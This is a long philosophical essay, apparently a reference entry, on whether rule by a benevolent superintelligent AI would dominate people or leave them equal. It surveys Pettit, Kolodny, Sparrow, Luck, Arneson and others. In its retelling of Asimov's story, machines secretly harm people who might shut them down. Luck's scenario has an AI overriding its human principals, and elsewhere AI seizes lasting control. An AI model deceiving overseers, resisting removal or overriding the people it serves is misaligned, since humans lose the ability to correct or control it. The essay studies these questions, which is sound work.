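Pettit reports that Kolodny considers it a kind of category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body. This is plausible, because it is odd to say that a woman ranks below the Ministry of Transport, though she can rank below her boss. But the argument is about groups. Kolodny contrasts natural individuals with collectives and "artificial persons", an old term for bodies such as corporations and states, and an AI is artificial in a different sense. A vast number of programs that reached decisions together might resemble a ministry, but a single agent that listened to people's pleas and granted or refused them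 would be much more like a king.

Kolodny also traces the human dislike of subordination to the pecking orders of other social animals. Hens rank themselves against other hens and not against the farmer, so this history might explain why people would resent a human ruler more than a machine. It would not show that they were right to, because a reaction can be reasonable in situations that did not exist when it evolved, such as fear of falling beside an open aeroplane door.

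In his 2025 replies, Kolodny says that the restriction seems plausible in itself. His theory may offer no further defense of it. Sharp objects that Kolodny bases the claim to improvement on an interest in a flourishing life but never explains what interest underlies the claim against inferiority. If we knew that interest, we could check whether an AI ruler would damage it. Sharp suggests that hierarchies might be objectionable because they harm people's agency. An AI could do that too. He also suggests that hierarchies might violate the respect that people owe to agents, in which case it would matter whether the AI could show or deny respect.

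Basic moral equality may provide a better reason for the restriction. People can ask a human ruler, "Who are you to rule me?", because the ruler is worth no more than they are. Nobody asks this of the tide, although fishermen have to arrange their lives around it. Living under a very complicated AI with no moral standing may be more like living by the tides, in which case the restriction is justified. But this reason does not cover an AI that is itself someone, because people can ask it the same question, and being made of silicon is no answer.

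Suppose the people of a remote province know their governor only from his letters. He settles their disputes, sets their taxes and refuses some of their petitions. After twenty years they learn that the governor has always been a machine. If the restriction is correct, and nobody was directing the machine, they have had no superior for those twenty years, although they waited, pleaded and obeyed just as they would have under a man. Some of them might be relieved and others more humiliated than before. Researchers could find out by experiment which reaction is more common, but not which is justified.

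According to Pettit, Kolodny grants that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable apart from any inferiority, although he finds inferiority more obviously objectionable. Kolodny also writes that domination is hard to make sense of unless we can identify "some person, group, or thing that dominates". A machine is a thing, so everybody in the reference case may be dominated even if nobody there has a superior.

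### Whether equal powerlessness is worth having

Even if the restriction holds and the citizens are equals, their equality may be worth very little. In his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991), the British philosopher Derek Parfit raised what he called the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, even though it would help no blind person. Many people find this absurd and conclude that equality has no value when it benefits nobody.

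The same objection applies to power. Suppose an old charter gives five votes each to the 100 villagers who have lived in the valley longest, and one vote each to the other 800. The village could change this by giving everybody one vote, or by abolishing votes and letting the AI decide. Either reform would make the villagers equal to each other, so someone who cares only about whether any villager ranks above another has no reason to prefer giving everybody one vote.

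Taking power away from some people can benefit others, even if those others do not receive it. When the old settlers lose their extra votes, the newer villagers no longer have to live with neighbours who count for five times as much as they do. Eyesight is different, because nobody else is better off when people who can see go blind. So the defender of the AI can cite equality as a good reason to prefer rule by the AI to rule by a privileged few.

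This reply does not help when the villagers already have one vote each. If the AI then takes over, nobody is freed from a superior, and each villager loses a 900th of the say over the school and the roads. Equality among the villagers is no reason to make this change or to resist it, so anyone who wants to keep the vote needs a reason other than horizontal equality.

David Estlund, an American philosopher, argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that fairness alone cannot explain the value of democracy. If all we wanted was a procedure that treated everyone equally, the village could flip a coin to decide whether to build the dam. The coin would favour nobody, and nobody would have more influence over it than anyone else, but this would not be democracy, and few people would want to be governed this way. Estlund thinks voting after public discussion is better than a coin partly because it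 tends to produce better decisions.

That answer is risky for a democrat in the reference case, because the AI treats people as equally as the coin does and makes better decisions than the voters. In a paper on epistocracy, his term for superior rule by the wise, Estlund notes that some philosophers defend democracy by appealing to a right to equal power or to arrangements without hierarchy. Such a right is a good objection to government by a committee of professors, but a much weaker one to government by a machine that leaves everyone with the same power and ranks nobody below their neighbour. Voters do have some actual influence, which people governed by a coin or an AI lack, but the value of that influence need not come from its being shared equally.

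How much the loss of influence matters depends partly on whether equality is only the absence of superiors. Kolodny writes that a solitary hermit has no master. As Wilson explains, Kolodny's objection to hierarchy does not depend on the value of any egalitarian relationship, and people can have it against others who will never be their friends. Wilson doubts that equality is only the absence of superiors. He argues that people are vulnerable to each other, and that equal relationships assure them that others will not try to subordinate them. In the reference case, the AI could supply that assurance. A villager would not need to trust her neighbours if she knew that the AI would stop them from bullying her. But she would then have one less reason to build equal relationships with them, which would be a step towards Tocqueville's society of strangers. Wilson also raises the possibility that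 sharing power is itself an important part of relating as equals. If it is, the citizens of the reference case lack part of equality itself, rather than some other good.

Kolodny might think that they lose less than this. He doubts that belonging to a self-governing community is valuable. He agrees that it is important for people to understand their fellow citizens' views, but points out that they could learn these from discussions with no influence over policy. Tocqueville would have doubted that people would keep attending such discussions, for example about a road whose route the AI had already chosen.

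Dworkin explains what would be missing by comparing a democratic community to an orchestra, whose players each count a performance as their own success only if the whole orchestra plays well. Citizens who act together can likewise be proud or ashamed of what their community does. In the reference case, citizens can admire a good decision about the valley or deplore a bad one, but they can't be proud or ashamed of it, because they did not make it.

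### When the AI obeys a few people

All of this changes if the AI takes orders from five people, even if they are no richer than anyone else. By the principle of supersession, everyone subject to the AI is then subordinate to those who control it, just as a person whom the police arrest on a minister's orders is under the minister's power. This is true even though the AI is a machine, and even if the five mean well. Their power is permanent and inescapable, and it covers everything. If they had to carry out the citizens' votes, and the citizens could replace them, there would be much less to object to. Without those constraints, the arrangement is an oligarchy even if everyone is equally wealthy.

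The people who designed the AI and then lost all control over it would be harder to classify. They have no more power over it than anyone else, so they seem to be in the same position as a constitution's dead framers. But they are alive, and their neighbours may have to live by their ideas about family life or old age for as long as the AI rules.

An AI that nobody commands might also listen to some people more than others. Suppose it consults the public about the dam and finds one brewer especially thoughtful, so that his opinions affect its decisions more often than other people's do. Dworkin would not object if the brewer had earned this influence by study or good character. Kolodny would ask whether everyone had had the same opportunity to influence the AI. If the AI gave the brewer a private hearing that it refused to others, he would have a kind of power over them, even though he never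 gave an order.

Secret control is the most awkward case for this theory. On Pettit's reading, Kolodny thinks that greater power makes someone a superior only if the people concerned register it, for example because the stronger person uses it noticeably or the weaker one submits. He also takes Kolodny to think that power people wrongly believe someone has can have the same effect. Suppose an engineer has a hidden key that would let her command the AI, but she has never used it or told anyone. On this reading, her neighbours are still her equals. But if they wrongly believed that the postman had such a key, and began to flatter and obey him, they would be his inferiors. On Pettit's own theory, the neighbours are not the engineer's equals, because people can be under someone's power without knowing it.

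## The view that even a benevolent AI would be a master

Pettit's theory belongs to republicanism, a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. The Romans used the word *dominatio* for the relation in which a slave depended on a master's will. According to Pettit, a slave lacked liberty no matter how much the master allowed. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, say the same about wives in the nineteenth century. A woman with a kind husband was better off than one with a cruel husband, but she could do as she liked only as long as he stayed kind.

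If republicans are right, the AI's benevolence in the reference case makes its subjects better off but not free. Philosophers have said much less about whether it leaves them equal to one another, which is a separate question.

### Pettit's conditions

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit writes that one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

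On Pettit's account, someone interferes in a choice by removing an option, replacing it (say, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An AI with the final say over law and force could do all of this. It could forbid a villager to sell his orchard, tax the sale, or mislead him about the orchard's value. A benevolent AI might never interfere, but this condition for domination requires only the capacity to do so. Pettit adds that a dominator must know it has this power, as a superintelligence surely would.

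Most republicans also hold that only agents can dominate, which is why bad weather dominates people only metaphorically. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve its goals in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. An AI that governs a society easily meets this standard, whether or not it is conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a milder case that already exists in some warehouses, where algorithms set people's workloads and can cut their hours or dismiss them, and the workers typically have no way to contest this. The entry offers this as a possible example of mastery without an agent as master, a description that would be harder to apply to rule by a superintelligence.

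Pettit calls power "arbitrary" when its holder can interfere or not as it pleases, and nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. (He later wrote of "uncontrolled" interference instead.) An AI can have arbitrary power even if it never acts capriciously and has excellent reasons for everything it does. The villagers may consider living near their parents' graves one of their most important interests. The AI may give this a lot of weight when it decides about the dam, but nobody can make it do so.

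The choices that matter most are what Pettit calls the basic liberties. These are choices important for living well in a given society that everyone can exercise at the same time, such as speaking freely, moving house and making contracts. People in the reference case make many such choices, and the AI usually leaves them alone. But the AI also decides where private life ends, so if a man can play the drums until midnight, it is because the AI permits it. Pettit gives a similar example of an employee whose boss could sack her for her political opinions but lets her express them.

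Every state interferes with people, at least by taxing them, so Pettit has to explain how a state could avoid dominating its citizens. In 1997 he answered that a decision is not arbitrary if people can contest it more or less effectively when it doesn't reflect their interests or ideas. In his 2026 paper he divides the state's power into the power to fence people in, the power to treat like cases differently, and the power to impose whatever uniform laws it likes. A constitution that the people uphold can restrain the first two, but elections, courts and protests are needed to restrain the third.

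Pettit also proposes a test for whether such a system protects each individual. If the state decides to build a prison behind someone's house, that person should have good reason to think this was just tough luck, and not necessarily the work of hostile or indifferent officials. The villagers under the AI have some reason to think this because they know the AI is benevolent. But their reason comes from the AI's character, whereas Pettit wants it to come from a system the citizens control together. If the AI became indifferent to them, they would have no other protection.

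By Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the others' power to interfere. The test depends on that power rather than on how people feel, so a timid person passes it with neighbours who have no power over her, even if she fears them, and a slave fails it with his master even if he is unafraid. The citizens of the reference case pass the test with each other, since none of them is anyone's employer or landlord. They may not fear the AI either, but Lovett and Pettit insist that protection has to hold even if the powerful party's preferences change, and by that standard the citizens fail the test with the AI.

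### Minsky's pets

In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that people might never get control back once computers had it. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Some people like this prospect. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2015 that people would want to be the family pet and be looked after.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that we should not want to be pets even if the owner is kind. A dog that has the run of the house has it only because its owner allows this. Sparrow complains that people who worry about superintelligence ask how to make it friendly and neglect the power it would have over us if they succeeded. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, sets out the argument formally. In slightly simpler words, it is this:

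1. People ought to want freedom.
2. People who want freedom ought not to want anything that dominates them.
3. Whatever is able to interfere arbitrarily with people's choices dominates them.
4. A superintelligence would be able to do this even if it were friendly.
5. People therefore ought not to want a superintelligence, even a friendly one.

The second and third premises come from Pettit. Someone might hope that friendliness makes a difference to the fourth, and Sparrow considers three ways it could.

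Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only when this was in our interests. He thinks that power exercised in our interests is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it. This follows directly from Pettit's definition, so anyone who accepts the definition should accept Sparrow's argument.

The AI might instead ask people what they want and then do it, as an executive carries out a legislature's decisions. Sparrow partly agrees, because people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he thinks a free people's government must be "hostage to reason", meaning that it has to justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and that they can check its power, ultimately by overthrowing it, if it fails to convince them. An AI that consulted the villagers before flooding the valley would meet the first requirement but not the second, since it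 could ignore what they told it.

Finally, designers might build an AI that never wants to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions about liberty to their limits. But if we know only that the AI will never want to harm us, it still could if it wanted to. To preserve our freedom, its designers would have to make it *impossible* for it to want to act against our interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way. He also doubts that a machine so limited would be an agent, or genuinely intelligent, and he worries that its fixed idea of our interests might come to differ from our own.

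Sparrow's doubt about agency is strange, because if only agents can dominate and this machine is not an agent, then it does not dominate us and the rescue has worked. The worry about our interests is much stronger. An AI that cannot want to harm the villagers might still move them to the city against their will, because the city has better hospitals and the AI puts their health above the churchyard. Pettit regards such paternalism as a clear example of domination, because the powerful party imposes its own interpretation of someone's interests and discounts that person's own.

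Sparrow also uses the eyeball test. He writes that people will be no more reassured by looking into the AI's surveillance cameras, and that they will have an incentive to pander to it, as cats and dogs work to please the people who feed them. This is plausible if the AI's friendliness is uncertain, but less so in the reference case, where pandering would be pointless because the AI already acts for everyone's good. The argument does not need this prediction, though, because it rests on the AI's power rather than on how people respond to it.

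### Whether God would be a master too

Luck replies that if Sparrow's argument is sound, we should not want God to exist either, because God could interfere in our choices and we cannot control whether God does. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal conception of God as omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free. Such a being would know which action was best and would have no irrational impulse to do anything else, so it would also be perfectly good. It might never intervene in the world.

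Luck then looks for a difference between God and a friendly AI that would make Sparrow's conclusion apply only to the AI. God's goodness is not such a difference, because Sparrow has already said that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Nor would it help if God considered people's wishes before acting, since people could not overthrow a God who ignored them. People also cannot look God in the eye as equals. God cannot want to do evil, but few people conclude from this that God is not an agent, so Luck suggests that an AI that could not want to be unfriendly might be an agent too.

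So people who want God to exist, whether or not they believe in God, must reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck suggests rejecting the first. He thinks we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. He calls this being "optimally free".

To support this, Luck imagines two futures in which a friendly AI helps humanity become rich and decadent. In both, people decide to protect their luxury by attacking any alien civilisation that might threaten it. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though its AI dominates people. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should dominate their children to some extent, because the only way to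 prevent this would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy.

A defender of Sparrow could accept the conclusion about God, as the anarchist Bakunin did when he wrote that if God really existed, it would be necessary to abolish him. This will not persuade most religious people, but the argument was not meant to depend on religion.

Another answer is that people can decide whether to build a superintelligence, but nobody decides whether God exists. Someone might be glad to live under a good God and still refuse to help make another master. Theists often think that God has a right to rule people because God created them, and an AI that people created could not claim that right. This difference may affect whether we should mind being dominated, but it doesn't affect whether God dominates us in Pettit's sense, which depends on power and control, not rights.

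The example of the two futures also proves less than Luck needs. No republican thinks freedom includes a liberty to exterminate one's neighbours, because the basic liberties must be choices that everyone can exercise together. The AI could have the power to stop wars of extermination without having the power to decide about dams and drums, so the example supports, at most, a guardian with a limited mandate. Parents have broad power over their children, but only until the children grow up. Luck acknowledges that adults are different and does not argue that humanity is too immature to govern itself.

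Luck is right, though, that freedom from domination is one good among others, and that an AI might prevent so much suffering that giving up this freedom would be worthwhile. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets. So the two philosophers disagree less about the AI's power than about how much to regret it. Luck never shows that a friendly AI would not dominate us, and he ends by saying he is not particularly confident that it would be the right kind of dominator.

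### Whether anyone can avoid domination

If people always dominate one another, it is hard to see what is special about an AI that does. Kolodny, who holds that the real complaint is against social inferiority, raises this difficulty for republicans, following an argument by Thomas Simpson. It seems that other people could encroach on you if they all willed to, and good laws would not help, since the people who enforce them might join in. So if others dominate you whenever they could interfere, everyone around you always dominates you. Giving citizens the power to check the state makes this worse, because a people strong enough to control a government is strong enough to crush any individual.

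Lovett and Pettit answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of the people who live along her route could overpower her together, but none of them could do it alone. Even if two of them would like to, they do not dominate her unless each knows that the other is willing, each knows that the other knows this, and there is an obvious plan. Until then they are only a potential team. Similarly, a stranger who might one day acquire power over you does not have power over you now.

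Some groups do meet these conditions before they have done anything. Lovett and Pettit imagine an African American entering a café full of white customers in a southern state in the early twentieth century. All the customers know that if one of them tells him to get out, the rest will back that person up. They dominate him even if nobody says a word. By contrast, citizens who are ready to resist a tyrannical government have no shared plan for persecuting one of their neighbours, and anyone who proposed one would probably meet opposition. Pettit compares them to drivers, who can together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists.

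This answer works fairly well, but it implies that the jogger in the park is free only because two men who would like to attack her have not discovered each other. Kolodny objects that ignorance is hardly the kind of external constraint republicans were looking for, and that people are likely to discover what they could do together. Pettit grants that they may, but says this would show only that domination is likely to occur, not that it already has. His reply is consistent, but it might not reassure the jogger much.

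Whatever we think of the jogger, the answer does not apply to the AI, which does not need to find accomplices or agree on a plan because it already commands all the force in society and knows it. So republicans can deny that the café's customers usually dominate each other and still hold that the AI dominates them all.

Gädeke (2019) raises a related puzzle about muggers. If the mere capacity to interfere is enough for domination, an armed mugger dominates everyone he could shoot, which seems too many people. If he dominates only the person he points his gun at, it is hard to explain domination as a lasting social condition. She concludes that we should distinguish domination, which has a structural basis, from the mugger's opportunistic power. Even on her stricter view, the AI would dominate people if the society's laws and customs supported its power, as they would if people had grown up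 with the AI as their lawful ruler.

### One value or several

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, has a different reason for avoiding the republican ideal. He thinks that eliminating every possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable, and that the ideal conflates several concerns that explain more when considered separately. Kolodny partly agrees, calling the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of concerns about invasion and about social hierarchy.

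Lazar replaces it with three values. The first is negative liberty, which he understands as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. The second is relational equality, in roughly Anderson's sense. The third is collective self-determination, in which people jointly shape the terms of their shared life. If one party has power over another, the weaker party is at risk of wrongful interference, and the two presumably do not relate as equals. If one party has power over everybody else, they are not governing themselves together.

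Lazar was writing about the computational systems that companies and governments already use to govern people, not about a superintelligence. In the reference case, his three values would be affected differently. Liberty might increase, because a benevolent and competent AI would rarely interfere with people wrongfully and would stop them from wrongfully interfering with each other. People would lose almost all self-determination. Relational equality might survive among people, but it would be lost between people and the AI, if an AI is the kind of thing that can be anyone's equal.

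This is more informative than saying that the AI dominates everyone. It shows, for example, why someone might welcome the AI as a policeman but object to it as a legislator. But republicans would deny that liberty is safe merely because the risk of interference is low. IEET's *Freedom*, a think tank's blog post on Pettit, explains what he calls the ingratiation argument. If freedom were only the absence of interference, a servant could make himself free by flattering his master until the master left him alone. Pettit finds this absurd. The same objection applies to Lazar's version of liberty, since flattery also lowers the risk of interference.

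The argument is weaker against an AI that does not respond to flattery. The villagers would not have to grovel to live as they like, and their lives would not be much like the servant's. Republicans can say that the villagers still depend on the AI's will, but they and Lazar disagree about whether that dependence is itself a loss of freedom. Both sides can agree that people lose control over their common life, and Lazar's terms describe that loss more directly.

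### From unfree to unequal

Sparrow writes that freedom requires a kind of equality that pets and their owners lack. That may be true, but two dogs with the same owner can still be each other's equals. If the AI has uncontrolled power over Anna and Ben, neither is the AI's equal, but it doesn't follow that they are unequal to each other. To conclude that the citizens of the reference case are unequal to one another, we would need a further premise about how being subject to the same AI affects their relations with each other.

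Sparrow does not argue that people ruled by an AI would cease to be one another's equals. He writes about humanity as a single party facing the machine, and so does Luck. Pettit comes closer. He says that being a free person means having basic liberties that are adequately secure and as secure as other people's, and he quotes Cicero's remark that liberty is not liberty at all unless it is equal throughout. Someone could infer that being equals *as citizens* means sharing the status of a free person. People who all lack that status would then not be equal citizens, just as two people who have never married are not equal partners in a marriage.

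Pettit does not draw this conclusion himself, and it fits awkwardly with his theory. He treats domination among citizens and domination by the state as separate problems. He also thinks that good laws protect people from each other just by being there, like antibodies in the blood, and the AI's laws could presumably do this as well as a parliament's. The AI could repeal the law that stops Ben from bullying Anna, but until it does, Ben has no power over her. He might come to have it, but Pettit insists against Kolodny that such a possibility is not yet domination. The inference about citizens also shows only that Anna and Ben are not equal *citizens*, not that either of them ranks above the other.

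Lazar argues from a different premise, that social relations depend partly on how people understand them. On his view, people who cannot tell whether others are treating them as equals do not have equal relations. If the villagers cannot find out why the AI flooded their valley and not another, or whether it gives complaints from the city more weight, they might begin to suspect that it favours city residents. But this problem comes from the AI's secrecy more than its power, and a ruler that explained its decisions in a way people could check might avoid it.

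A republican could try one more premise, which none of these writers states. If freedom that depends on someone's permission is not really freedom, then perhaps equality that depends on someone's permission is not really equality. For example, two sisters might live on equal allowances from a trustee who may change the shares at any time, and neither sister can prevent this. Anna and Ben are in a similar position, because the AI could give Ben authority over Anna tomorrow.

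The comparison with freedom is imperfect, however. The trustee's power already affects each sister's control over her own life, because her plans depend on the trustee's will, but it does not yet affect how the sisters stand to each other, unless they start competing for favour. The premise therefore seems to show only that their equality is insecure. A republican who claims that the AI's subjects are already unequal to each other still has to explain why equality must be secure to exist.

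## The view that a wiser ruler could secure equality

People who are equals only as long as an AI allows it may be no worse off than citizens of a democracy, whose equality depends on the majority. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, asks readers to picture mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland with a stable Protestant majority that passes laws to subordinate Catholics. Every Catholic can vote and speak freely, yet the society is rigidly hierarchical. People in power often favour relatives, friends and those who share their religion. An AI with no relatives and no religion would lack these motives, and it could protect a minority that always loses elections. On this view, equality is safest under a ruler who is wiser than everyone else and belongs to no faction.

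This hope is older than computers, since Plato wanted philosophers to rule. *Plato Meets Artificial Intelligence* recounts that he forbade them property and families of their own to make them impartial, and that in his last work he settled for mixed government under law as second best. Although Pettit holds that even a kind master is a master, he has remarked that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain a republic. Someone who took this literally might conclude that people who want a republic should give its offices to machines.

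### Judging rulers by their results

Arneson is an instrumentalist about government who holds that a society ought to have whichever political system would produce the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this approach with valuing democracy for something inherent in it, such as its fairness. For an instrumentalist, even a dictatorship with miserable results would be the right choice if every alternative were worse.

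Instrumentalists can disagree about which results are best, and some might count equality among them. Arneson imagines a "social egalitarian leader" who holds unrivaled political power and uses it to keep everyone else equal. This society is not fully equal, because the leader stands above the rest, but it might be more equal than any democracy possible there. If Kolodny is right that people can be inferior only to other natural persons, replacing the leader with an AI would remove the remaining inequality.

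Arneson addresses a similar argument to republicans. Suppose a troll under a bridge could stop people from crossing but is firmly disposed never to do so, and everyone knows this. On Pettit's theory, the troll still dominates them. Suppose also that only a government like the troll, with power it would never abuse, could stop private citizens from bullying and threatening each other. Arneson argues that people who want to reduce domination should then support that government, because power that nobody abuses is less bad than power that bullies use every day. This seems right, but it shows only that a benevolent AI could be the least bad option for republicans, who could still regret needing it.

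Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to a say in collective decisions. He imagines five strangers stranded on a steep mountain who must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced mountaineers, and the other two, who know nothing about mountains, demand an equal vote on the route. Arneson thinks the three may refuse and may use their greater strength to force the others to comply. The novices' votes would endanger other people, so the refusal need not be paternalistic. He thinks the same would be true if the descent took the rest of their lives.

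The example is persuasive mainly because all five people want the same thing, to get down alive. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, argued in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that guardians would need more than technical knowledge. They would also have to know what is good for people and be disposed to pursue it. He doubted that there is a science of what is good for people, because most political decisions involve trade-offs and risks that experts can describe but cannot settle. Suppose one route down the mountain carries no risk of death, but everybody who takes it will lose a few toes to frostbite, while another is warmer but carries a one-in-fifty risk of a fatal avalanche. The mountaineers know these odds better than the novices do, but it isn't clear that they are better judges of whether the novices should give up toes to avoid the avalanche risk.

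Like Bakunin, Dahl objected that experts know too little and that power corrupts them. These objections are weaker against a benevolent superintelligence, but Dahl also distinguished delegating a decision from giving up control of it. Most familiar examples of sensible deference to experts, such as taking a doctor's advice, are delegation, so they offer little support for a ruler that no one can remove.

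### Whether voters must be competent

Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) attacks equal suffrage more directly. He points out that voting gives people power over others, unlike choosing one's own job or religion. If a jury convicts a man without considering the evidence, he can complain that it had no right to decide his fate. Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against an electorate that chooses a government in ignorance. A single vote hardly ever changes the result of an election, so voters have little reason to become better informed. He proposes trying epistocracy, for example by giving extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge.

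Rule by an AI would avoid the objection that epistocracy insults the people who fail the test, since no citizen would have more power than another. However, Brennan's jury example only shows that decision-makers must be good enough. A defendant with a careful jury cannot demand a retrial just because a cleverer jury is available. If ordinary voters could reach the required standard, perhaps with advice from an AI, Brennan's principle would give nobody a right to a better ruler. To defend AI rule in that case, he would need an argument from results, like Arneson's.

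Arneson argues that a test of competence can identify people who know a lot about public affairs and reason well about means and ends, but that these people may put their abilities to bad use. Nobody knows how to construct a neutral test for the ability to recognise justice. The problem is worse for an AI. It might pass every examination in medicine and economics that people could set, and people would still have to judge whether its decisions were just.

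The alternative is to choose a conception of justice first and then give power to those who will carry it out. Arneson imagines a party that holds a monopoly of power and uses it to enforce the philosopher John Rawls's principles of justice, except for the right to vote. Citizens keep their freedom of speech and conscience, and have fair opportunities to compete for good positions. Economic inequalities must benefit the worst off. Everybody may petition the government, but only the party decides. Designers could try to build an AI with the same programme. But Arneson says any moral doctrine is probably at least partly wrong. The party would have to admit that this applies to its own doctrine, and an AI that nobody can remove might enforce the error forever.

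Arneson himself supports democracy because of its results. He also denies that experts have a right to rule, even if they know all the important political truths. Voting might make people more public-spirited and cooperative, so citizens could live better in a democracy than under an expert government with better laws. A benevolent AI would presumably consider these effects. It might let the village run its own school, expecting the villagers to run it slightly worse but become better neighbours. But the AI would still decide how much to leave to them.

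### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. On this "service conception", authority is not a privilege of the ruler. Authority over a person is normally legitimate if he would act better on the reasons that apply to him by following the authority's directives than by working things out for himself. For example, people ought to pay their fair share towards the roads, but few could calculate it. A tax office that calculates it well has authority over them in this matter, and they should pay what it bills them instead of their own estimate.

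On this account, authority varies by person and subject, because it depends on who knows what. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's judgement about which drugs are safe. Under a superintelligence, this exemption would disappear, because no pharmacologist would know more about drugs than it did. Its authority could spread to almost every subject, though each extension would benefit the people who obeyed. It would not have to regard them as inferiors, just as a tax official can correct a taxpayer's arithmetic without doing so.

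Raz later made explicit that this authority applies only where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself. A woman may have good reason to choose her own husband even if the AI could choose a better one. Raz wrote mainly about individuals, so it is unclear how far this exception extends to groups. If the villagers have the same kind of reason to decide together what happens to their valley, the AI's superior judgement gives it no authority over that decision. If they have no such reason, and want only the best outcome, they should obey it. Much of the disagreement about a benevolent AI depends on whether groups have such a reason, which Raz's theory does not resolve.

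Arneson argues that an emergency can make obedience a duty. In another of his examples, a boat full of refugees sinks near a beach, and only a few of the sunbathers have the training to organise a rescue. Everyone on the beach ought to help, and the others can help effectively only by following the trained sunbathers' instructions, so they have a duty to obey. He extends the argument to government. People have a duty to protect each other from violence, so they would have a duty to cooperate with a nondemocratic government if no other kind could provide that protection, a condition he calls a "big if".

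Estlund, who warned that expertise does not make someone the boss, accepts part of this. In *Democratic Authority* he imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash and orders a passenger to help the injured. He thinks the passenger would be wrong to refuse to accept her orders, and that this is enough to give her authority. But he holds that in politics a claim to authority needs a justification acceptable from every qualified point of view. People can reasonably disagree about who is wise, even if some really are wiser. Highly educated voters might also share unidentified biases that outweigh the benefit of their education.

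An AI partly escapes these objections because its superiority might be much more obvious than that of any group of voters. But being obviously better at engineering would not make it obviously better at moral judgement, so someone could still reasonably doubt its judgement of what a churchyard is worth. And if people trained the AI on their own writings, it might acquire a bias that they all share and therefore cannot see.

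### Equality that people can see

Isaac Asimov's 1950 short story "The Evitable Conflict" describes a benevolent machine government. In 2052, four supercomputers called Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions. War and want have ended, but the Machines seem to make small mistakes. Stephen Byerley, the world's elected leader, notices that the mistakes hurt prominent members of a movement against the Machines, and he suspects sabotage. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, explains that the mistakes are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity needs them, so they slightly harm people who might remove them, and they keep this secret to avoid resistance. Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because economic and natural forces always determined what people did.

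The Machines may give everybody's interests equal weight. The people they harm suffer only a little, and everyone benefits from peace. But someone who loses his position cannot tell whether a Machine made an error, removed him for his opinions or sacrificed him for the common good, and even the world's leader has to ask an expert to find out.

Thomas Christiano, an American philosopher, would object to that secrecy. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) he argues that justice requires treating people as equals in a way they can see for themselves. People disagree about justice, and their opinions tend to favour their own interests, often without their noticing. A ruler who imposes one opinion on everybody may sincerely believe it is fair, but those who disagree can reasonably suspect that their interests count for less. With an equal vote, even the losing side can see that it was treated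 equally. Christiano also argues that a majority has no authority to deprive people of basic rights, because doing so publicly treats them as inferiors. The Protestant majority in Arneson's example would therefore fail his test.

A superintelligence might not have the biases that lead human rulers to favour themselves. This weakens Christiano's argument, but the argument also depends on the limitations of the people being ruled. If the AI floods the valley after a calculation that would take a villager a thousand years to read, he can trust the result but cannot see that it treats him as an equal. A shorter explanation might satisfy him only because the AI was good at persuading people, and he would have no way to find out.

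Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that governments could make people freer and more equal by replacing officials' discretion with automated systems. When the law lets a police officer search anyone he reasonably suspects, a pedestrian depends on the officer's judgement, and even a well-meaning officer has power over her that other people lack. An automated system's decisions don't depend on its mood or on whether she defers to it. Sparks and Jayaram also think that it cannot dominate anyone, because it has no will of its own. They add conditions to prevent anyone else from using the system to dominate people. For instance, the people's representatives should introduce it, and citizens should be able to contest its decisions.

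This is a good argument for speed cameras, but it does not carry over to a superintelligent ruler. Sparks and Jayaram value automation because it removes discretion, whereas people want a superintelligence for its judgement. A machine that applied the same fixed rule to every valley would be predictable but not especially wise. Giving the churchyard special consideration would require discretion, and the machine's subjects would again depend on a judgement they could not predict. Defenders of a wise AI therefore cannot assume that it would have all the advantages of an impartial rule.

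Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, share Christiano's interest in visible equality. They study systems that summarise what large groups of people think, and they oppose letting such systems make binding decisions, however sophisticated they become. Counting votes is crude, but voters can see that each of them counts once, and they know that the others can see it too. Nobody can see this inside a language model. Revel and Pénigaud also worry about blind deference. People authorise ordinary experts conditionally, and can withdraw the authorisation if the experts do badly. But if everyone considered a judgement superintelligent, nobody might be qualified to resist it, and the authorisation would then become unconditional.

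Deferring to better judgement is not always degrading. Chess players accept a computer's verdict on a position without thinking less of themselves, but they can test the verdict by playing on, and it concerns only chess. Political judgements cannot be tested against an outcome as decisive as checkmate. The argument also applies even if the AI is not superintelligent, since people would defer just as blindly to a mediocre system with a good reputation.

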